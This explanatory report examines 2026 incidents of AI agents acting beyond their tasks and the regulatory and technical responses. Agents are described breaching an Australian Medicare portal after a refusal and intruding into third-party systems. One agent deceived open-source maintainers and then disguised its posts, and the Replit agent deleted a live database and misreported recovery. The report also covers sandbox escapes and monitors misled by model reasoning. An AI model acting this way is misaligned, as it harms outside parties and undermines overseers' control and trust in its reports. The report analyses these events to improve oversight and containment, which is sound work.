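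Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated everything as simulated, in line with the model's reasoning. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

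### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company reasoned that it had asked the models to attack something and told them that nothing they could reach was real, so their mistake was arguably reasonable.

This explanation never fit Opus 4.7 well, because the model had worked out that its target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic's answer was that the model assumed the company had agreed to take part. Later tests partly support this. When researchers interrupted replays of the attack to ask questions, the model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. But when they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's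 live systems, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. In replays without such questions, it raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

The false belief is also a weaker excuse in the other two cases than it first appeared. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did, and only an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from publishing the package to the real registry. Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models, but when the run was replayed from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions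 only 5.5% of the time.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the intrusions possible and the models' conduct determined how far they went. Anthropic's mistake in July was treating them as rivals. The operational explanation was not especially flattering to Anthropic either, since an unchecked network connection is an ordinary lapse with a known remedy.

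No comparable remedy exists yet for the models' conduct. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models also did so, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it was fake. But a rate of about a third is still far too high to rely on better training and leave the sandbox unchecked.

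Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. By 9 September, the company had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that the work was still under way in October. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it covered how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the intrusions. METR had published no findings from that investigation by then.

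### Meta's disclosure and the British test

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also exploited a weakness in a third party's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Jyoti Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed and denied that it was a sandbox escape. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in Irregular's incidents. Several of the world's largest AI developers therefore depended on one small company's network settings. In a letter,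 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless directed its questions at Meta's own safeguards, including how the company authorises tests with reduced protections.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. It then recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, EDRM reports. In the most serious episode, between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to get the volunteer maintainers of a real open-source project to accept or run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged its contribution, the agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. The institute found that the attempts failed and identified no resulting harm.

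Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, says the British case involved no containment failure, since no agent tried to leave the sandbox. That is accurate about the sandbox, but a sandbox does little to protect outsiders from an agent whose operator has connected it to the internet on purpose, so the operator needs other limits on what the agent can do there. The institute's routine security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, less than four days after the activity began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion. For future tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

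## The Medicare portal: an agent with permitted web access that ignored a refusal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Like the agents in the British test, it had been given internet access by its operator. OpenAI had set it a research question and expected it to answer from published figures. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, told the New York Times that this might be the first time an agent had chosen on its own to hack a government.

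### What the agent reached

The question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that such questions train models to find and interpret public information. The experimental model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

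The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based largely on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, records that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. The portal refused it some information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying that the agent then "effectively hacked into that medical portal and got that information anyway".

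OpenAI says the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient or client records. This is plausible because, as Cyprus Mail reports, Marles said the site contained no individual claims, benefit payments, bank details or medical histories. The credentials were probably the most sensitive material taken, but the government said in September that it had seen no sign of a wider compromise.

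The portal was an old system with weak protection. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, has asked for the data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site, Information Age reports. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

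OpenAI's models had also visited the sites of three other Australian agencies, and Marles said at first that they had behaved as any member of the public might. But a few days later, OpenAI said that a model had used the credentials of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool and received internal settings and operational logs. At Victoria's health department, it said, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information the department had meant to be accessible.

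### The missing control

In this case, OpenAI lacked an effective limit on what the agent could do after it reached the government statistics site. No sandbox failed, and a list of approved addresses would not have helped, because an agent with this task ought to visit such a site.

An operator could give a research agent a tool that only retrieves pages, or run a monitor outside the model that ends the session when the agent keeps trying after a refusal. But the retrieval tool would miss legitimate data, because many sites release their figures only in response to a query. The monitor cannot always distinguish a refusal from a technical fault, or a public interface from one left open by mistake. The Medicare case was fairly clear, since the portal had refused the agent and the agent then ran commands on the server. The New South Wales case is harder, because the tool supplied its credentials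 to every visitor's browser.

The Australian Signals Directorate calls it specification gaming when an agent uses a loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with the user's intent. Instructing this model to use only public sources would be a weak remedy, since it had already ignored a refusal.

OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). This solves the problem for research runs but not for products, because customers use agents to work on live websites, where the operator still needs some control over the agent's conduct.

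### OpenAI's series of published cases

OpenAI says the breach happened because its model had trouble finding the figures and then took actions the company did not intend. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes the company as conceding that the access "should not have happened". Other agents had behaved similarly before June. On 25 and 26 May, an OpenAI agent looking for photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre tried to break into a University of New Mexico digital library, failed, and flooded the university's server with requests. On 28 May, after a query failed, another agent probed Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics, for weaknesses.

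On 16 September OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework. It covers unauthorised actions, evasion of oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) says a case can qualify even if it harmed no one. The first batch had six cases, and by mid-October there were 19, most from May or June. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October.

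OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added in October as critical, and both resemble the Medicare breach. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website after bypassing the controls that had first blocked it. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third case, a model used cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to pay for something it needed in a test. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen them.

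The hospital case also suggests that OpenAI's grading sometimes rewarded such behaviour, as it had with the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Another AI model graded the answers and marked some improperly obtained ones correct.

The count of nineteen cases does not reliably show how often this happens. Some involved no intrusion, such as one in which a model put a document online so that it could cite it. But the count may also be too low, since OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Its review was still under way, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that it goes back to tests from November 2025. OpenAI also chooses what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the framework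 but described it as "internal and voluntary", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, Australian time. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, four weeks later and almost twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. Gallagher learned of the breach on 17 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard about it that weekend and made it public on 24 September.

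Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The mailbox was a strange choice. Services Australia's public page for people who find weaknesses in its systems, *Report a cyber security system risk*, says it is not for reporting cyber-attacks and refers those to a form on the Directorate's website. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher might, although its own model had already exploited the flaw. OpenAI also had better contacts in Canberra. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

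IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations, and that it now thinks it is better to inform them even with partial information.

That defence is weaker because the extra time did not produce an accurate notice. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the data the model had retrieved. The error is serious because a victim who believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. A two-line warning in August, with details to follow, would have served Services Australia better than a notice that took four weeks to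 check and was still wrong about credentials.

The government also had delays. Five days passed between the email and the report to the Directorate, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the National Office of Cyber Security knew. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who thought the most important lesson was how long both sides had taken to detect the breach.

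### Who had a duty to notify

Australian law seems not to have required OpenAI to tell anyone sooner. Its main notification duties fall on the organisation that suffers a breach, on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who won't report it. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI did not hold the data, and the data was not personal. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires the entity responsible for a critical asset to report cyber incidents that affect it, but this duty does not extend to a developer whose agent enters someone else's asset. The Cyber Security Act 2024 added a duty to report ransom payments, which is irrelevant here.

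Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November, also reports that disclosing such incidents is currently up to the companies.

The assumption behind these laws fails when the intruder is an identifiable company that keeps logs. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month, so Services Australia could not have reported it during that time. At the October inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify Australian authorities within days. Orr also said Anthropic had looked for unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government systems and found none.

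### The offences in the Criminal Code

Some Australian experts called for a prosecution. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should consider enforcing existing intrusion laws before writing new ones. The closest fit is section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute, which requires a prosecutor to prove three things:

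- the defendant caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data;
- the defendant intended to cause that access or modification;
- the defendant knew that it was unauthorised.

Prosecutors could probably prove the first element. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and launching an agent with live web access plausibly does. "Restricted" data means data behind an access control system. The portal's refusals suggest that it had one, although a defence lawyer would point out that the server then carried out instructions from a visitor with no password. The offence extends to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so geography is not a serious obstacle, but the attorney-general must consent to prosecuting a foreign company for conduct wholly overseas.

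Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge also requires awareness, so neither carelessness nor recklessness (unjustifiably taking a known, substantial risk) is enough. OpenAI's staff asked for public statistics and, on the company's account, learned of the breach in August. Learning of it afterwards does not count, because the mental element has to accompany the conduct. The model may well have recorded the refusal in its written reasoning, but it is not a legal person, and nothing in the Code attributes its reasoning to the people who launched it.

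The Code does have an unusually broad rule for companies. A prosecutor can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence by proving that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation. The intrusion attempts in May would be relevant evidence if managers knew of them and let similar runs continue. If managers did not know, this argument looks weak, because a culture of inadequate monitoring falls well short of one that tolerates hacking.

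The more serious offences do not fit any better. Section 477.1 requires an intention to commit or assist a further serious offence. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised changes to data that impair it or could do so. Recklessness about the impairment is enough for this offence, but the defendant must still know that the change was unauthorised. OpenAI says the agent wrote a small test file, which is unlikely to have impaired anything.

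### The review and the proposed law

Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. By November the police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* also quotes their view that there was "no identified need" for further action at that stage. The lack of an investigation is weak evidence about whether the breach was criminal. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have reported the breach itself. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

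In the same month the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, though it has not released the full report. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to have the AI Safety Institute, a government body, independently assess models. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, summarising The Guardian, lists the duties under consideration for AI companies. They would have to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules.

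The review also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Some news reports wrongly describe this offence as settled. It would avoid the difficulty with section 478.1, because a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company intended or knew of the intrusion. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures.

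Much would depend on the drafting. If "harm" means measurable loss, the Medicare breach might not qualify, since Albanese called its direct implications minor. The suggested wording also covers only the model's developer, not a business that connects someone else's model to the web with poor controls. "Reasonable steps" would also need to be defined, presumably using published security standards.

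Companies would have to report by a deadline, and HeadTopics expects those that report on time to receive some protection from penalties. That would give a developer a reason to report before it has finished investigating, which OpenAI failed to do in August. The government has not said how long the deadline will be. It expects to announce more details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce legislation in 2027.

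These reports would go to the government, which was also the victim in the Medicare case. If the victim were a private company or a university, it would hear nothing unless the law also required the developer or the regulator to warn it. The EU's AI Act likewise directs reports of serious incidents to a regulator, its AI Office (Fortune, 2026).

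## Written security standards for AI agents: the Five Eyes guidance and the work of NIST

Australia's proposed offence would depend on whether a developer had taken "reasonable steps", so security agencies' existing advice matters. The fullest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA and its Five Eyes partners released on 1 May 2026, ten weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. It deals mainly with organisations that adopt agents. Guidance for laboratories that test agents came only in October and November, after the summer's intrusions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent standards, but most of that work is still in draft or planned.

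### The five classes of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker takes over a trusted agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up, such as a permission that the system checks at start-up and never again.
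- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, deceive their operators or obey an attacker.
- Structural risks come from the links among agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell from the records which agent or decision caused an outcome.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The agencies classify this under behaviour, although the excessive permission contributed at least as much.

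Real incidents also span several classes. The Hugging Face intrusion involved all five: a shared credential, a package service with a route to the internet, very persistent models, a message board that linked separate tests, and actions that were hard to trace to a particular agent. The classes are therefore more useful as a checklist before an agent starts work than as a way to decide afterwards which failure mattered most.

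### The main controls

The agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete and a fresh check of authority at each request. Agents should be unable to change their own privileges, or to delegate work to other agents without a recorded, time-limited grant. An operator should keep a register of its agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on the register. OpenAI's research workloads, many of which logged in to one service with the same credential, would have failed this control.

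The guidance is most specific about who decides in its advice on approval. It says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should determine which actions need a person's consent. Its examples include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Requiring consent for outbound traffic is workable for an office assistant that rarely sends any. It would not have worked for OpenAI's tens of thousands of test agents, for which a fixed block makes more sense.

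The agencies advise operators to log tool use, messages between agents and changes in privileges. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them before it is carried out. The agencies also advise checking an agent's reports against the system's records. They concede that the logs of long-running agents are large, repetitive and hard to search, as Anthropic found.

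The last group of controls concerns reversibility. An operator should be able to return a system to a known good state, should classify actions by how easily it can undo them, and should set agents to stop and ask a person when in doubt. These measures protect the operator's own systems well but do much less for outsiders, because restoring a backup at OpenAI does nothing about data that an agent has copied from Hugging Face.

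More broadly, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, where they observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and describe how to approve high-stakes actions by combining a person's consent with the agreement of several agents. An organisation that took the advice literally would never need that procedure. The advice is best read as a recommendation to start with low-risk work until standards mature, which fits the agencies' recommendation to extend an agent's access and independence in stages. But they do not define "low-risk", and a task can become riskier while the agent is working on it.

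### A worked example: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Replit lets people build and run software by describing what they want. During the trial, the agent deleted a database that held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

According to Lemkin's posts at the time and the response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, the agent had the following access:

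- it could write and change the application's code;
- it could run commands without asking for approval of each one;
- it could change the live database, because Replit did not yet separate the database used for development from the one used by the finished application.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change anything, and had repeated the instruction several times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still ran a command that changes a database's structure, and the live records disappeared. Its later explanation was that some queries had returned nothing and that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of its own behaviour.

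The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Earlier in the project, the agent had also filled a database with invented people and misreported the results of tests.

The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance ten months later, so Replit could not have followed it. The case is still a useful test of the guidance because the facts are simple and nobody attacked the system.

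| What went wrong | Control in the Five Eyes guidance | Probable effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could change live data while doing development work | Least privilege, and separation of environments | Would have prevented the loss |
| It ran a destructive command with no one's consent | A person's approval before deletion of critical records | Would have prevented the loss if the reviewer understood the command |
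| The freeze was only an instruction | Hard constraints that an agent cannot override | Would have prevented the loss |
| The agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible | Rollback, and checks of an agent's reports against system records | Would have shortened the disruption |

Separating development data from live data is the strongest of these controls because it works whatever the agent does or the user approves. Software companies have done it for decades. An approval prompt is weaker because Lemkin was relying on the agent for technical knowledge and might have agreed to a command that looked routine. Rollback saved the data, but it nearly went unused because the agent had given false information about it.

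Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which removes access that the agent had only been instructed not to use during the freeze. The company also announced simpler restoration from backups and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code.

### NIST's work on agents

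NIST writes standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, announced in February 2026, is a programme of work and contains no requirements. It has three strands: support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent identity and security testing. The first strand is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines".

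Work on agent identity has advanced furthest, but it is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, describes a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercially available products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of its authors. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of the comments and is still asking what the project should cover and whether to build a demonstration at all. A draft project description is a later step.

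The most practical result so far is NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, in which Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on those comments to describe habits that make agents dangerous. People lend agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents keys that never expire and leave the keys in configuration files, where anyone who finds one can use it. Companies grant agents broad access, and an agent looking for a way to finish its task may then delete an entire dataset. Even an agent with narrow access may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July.

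Fisher and Galluzzo argue that established identity standards solve much of this inside a company, since they allow short-lived, single-purpose credentials. Consumer services are harder because a shop or government website often cannot distinguish an agent from the customer whose password it is using, and work on giving agents separate credentials tied to a user is at an early stage. Like Anthropic, Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of relying on approval prompts, because people tire of them.

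NIST's other project could eventually produce something closer to a specification. Special Publication 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use for their own systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular purpose, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines it as a "fully-specified" set of controls with supplementary guidance. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including one for single agents, one for several agents working together, and one for AI developers.

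More than a year later, both agent overlays were still only proposals. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, contains an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) but no draft for agents. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September requires federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The delay matters because the catalogue has a companion volume that sets out how an assessor should check each control, so an agent overlay could give auditors a procedure to follow, which general advice cannot do.

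### Guidance on test environments

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA, is complete but still voluntary. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in the summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The Five Eyes guidance came earlier, in May, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

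Many of the recommended practices address failures that had just occurred. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible and limits on communication between agents, both of which would have hindered the message boards at OpenAI. They advise developers to state the task's scope and limits in the agent's instructions, which Anthropic had not done in its prompt. They also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That warning will make it harder for a developer to argue that it could not reasonably have expected an unknown flaw in a supporting service.

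The practice on network access is less demanding. It consists of a strict list of approved destinations "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. OpenAI could have claimed to meet much of this before July, even though its package service gave agents a way out.

The agencies also define a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by late June, when agents took administrator rights over the package service, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker has then instructed the agent. The distinction matters little to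 a victim, but it determines whether investigators focus on the model or the attacker.

The agencies advise developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and to prevent agents from interfering with the monitors. According to National Law Review, they also suggest "canaries", decoys that no agent should touch, so that any contact reveals an escape. The agencies are cautious about using AI to monitor AI and ask that people verify the key facts. Following this advice would be a real change for the industry. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests because of the volume of data.

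The recovery practice is the most demanding. Before restarting, a developer should confirm that its monitors, network lists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI did not do enough of this on 7 July, when it resumed its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt service that agents got through within a day. But the practice applies only after a known incident. Anthropic's test range had been open to the internet for months without anyone noticing, so nothing would have prompted the check. The nearest equivalent for a first run is a general recommendation to test controls before using them.

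On 12 November, ASD's ACSC issued Australia's own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests of hacking ability, particularly tests that reduce a model's safeguards or give it access to tools, credentials or networks. The guidance advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to use credentials they can revoke quickly, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

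The Australian guidance would not obviously have applied to the Medicare breach. It concerns cyber capability tests and the use of agents in cyber defence, and OpenAI was training the agent involved to find public information. The American practices fit better because they cover training on long tasks of any kind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an example of what following such advice involves. After its agents acted against real people in July, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work around the start of October. This is the institute's own account, but it is evidence that a testing body can make these changes in about two months.

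### What the documents leave open

All this guidance is voluntary, unlike the security laws for sectors such as health and finance. The Five Eyes guidance also disclaims responsibility for any loss from relying on it. A court may still consult the documents, and National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care.

Timing limits that use of them. The summer's intrusions came before the documents on test environments, so a developer could fairly say in July that no government had published a detailed standard for its kind of work. That argument is weakened, though, because the May guidance already named developers among its readers, and least privilege, separate credentials and layered defences are much older than AI agents. The October practices mostly added detail about agents that cooperate, persist and look for weaknesses.

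Victims get little from any of these documents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave them dangerously exposed. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders, which would have helped Services Australia. Parnes still has a point, because the practices are written for the organisation running the agent and don't explain how a company that finds an unknown agent in its network can identify the developer or make it stop.

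Little of this advice is measurable, which is the larger problem for anyone who has to enforce it. The Five Eyes agencies call for "strong identity management" and "comprehensive logs" without specifying how strong or how complete these must be. They don't say how quickly an operator must be able to stop an agent, or what success rate a monitor must achieve. The American agencies ask each organisation to score the severity of its own incidents and leave a common scale for future work. Two developers could therefore follow the same advice and both claim to comply while reaching very different levels of protection.

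There are good reasons for vagueness. The technology changes quickly, a rule that suits a hacking test would severely limit an office assistant, and a fixed number can turn into a target that companies meet without becoming safer. Some recommendations also need no number because they are either met or not. An assessor can check in minutes whether an agent can write to its logs and whether a credential stops working at the end of the job.

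### Turning advice into a test

A testable requirement specifies what condition must hold, how to check it, what result counts as failure and what happens after a failure. "Limit the agent's network access" does none of this. A testable version would read: "Before each run, software inside the agent's environment, using the agent's own credentials, tries to contact outside addresses that the tester controls. If any attempt succeeds, the run does not start, and the system stores the result where the agent cannot alter it."

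The condition about not starting is easy to overlook. GitLab, which makes software development tools, explains that when its agents' sandbox cannot start, the job by default still runs without protection, with only a warning in the log. Administrators can now make the job fail instead, but GitLab cannot guarantee this when a project supplies its own software image, because the check only looks for whether the sandbox program is present. A requirement should therefore include proof that the block works, not just that it is installed.

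A failed connection is also ambiguous, because the network may be closed or the probe may be broken. Testers can tell which by first running the probe in an environment they have deliberately left open, where it should raise an alarm.

Outbound connections are one part of containment. A fuller engineering test, drawing on the published guidance and the failures of 2026, would have these steps:

1. List every system, address and credential that the run needs, and treat everything else as out of bounds.
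2. From inside the environment, try to cross that boundary by each available route, including domain-name lookups and supporting services.
3. Assume that the agent has taken control of one supporting service, and repeat the attempt from there.
4. Set off an alarm on purpose, and measure how long it takes until every affected agent has stopped.
5. Where the agent can change valuable data, delete a copy and restore it.

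By this test, containment is sufficient for a particular run if the attempts in steps 2 and 3 fail and the operator can stop the agent and repair its changes before serious harm is likely. A sandbox that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another. If a model is better at finding flaws, or runs without its usual safeguards, the boundary needs harder testing and the operator must be able to stop the agent faster.

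Step 2 would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's test range in a few seconds. It would probably also have found the gap OpenAI's agent escaped through in September, if the probe included domain-name lookups. It might well have missed the July escape, because OpenAI's direct block worked and the package service looked like a legitimate exception. Step 3 would have caught that escape, because the rebuilt service could still reach the internet. Replit would have failed step 2, because its development agent could change live data.

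A probe cannot prove that a boundary has no holes, because it covers only the routes that somebody thought to try. Capable models can help by searching for routes that people have missed, though the American agencies advise using them this way only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Someone may also change a setting after the probe, before a run that lasts for days has ended. Repeating the probe during the run reduces this risk.

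An agent with permitted internet access needs a different test. Its operator could set up a decoy website that refuses a request and then offers an easy workaround. The set-up fails the test if the agent uses the workaround and the operator's controls do not end the session. Running this test before June might have exposed the weakness behind the Medicare breach. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

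The time limit in step 4 is the hardest number to choose. The attack on Hugging Face took hours to spread, so a reliable stop within half an hour would have prevented most of the damage. The same limit would have done less about the malicious package that an Anthropic model published, because real systems ran it before the registry could remove it. When a single action can spread harm that quickly, an operator has to block it beforehand rather than rely on a faster alarm.

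## Security law for health, financial and infrastructure systems

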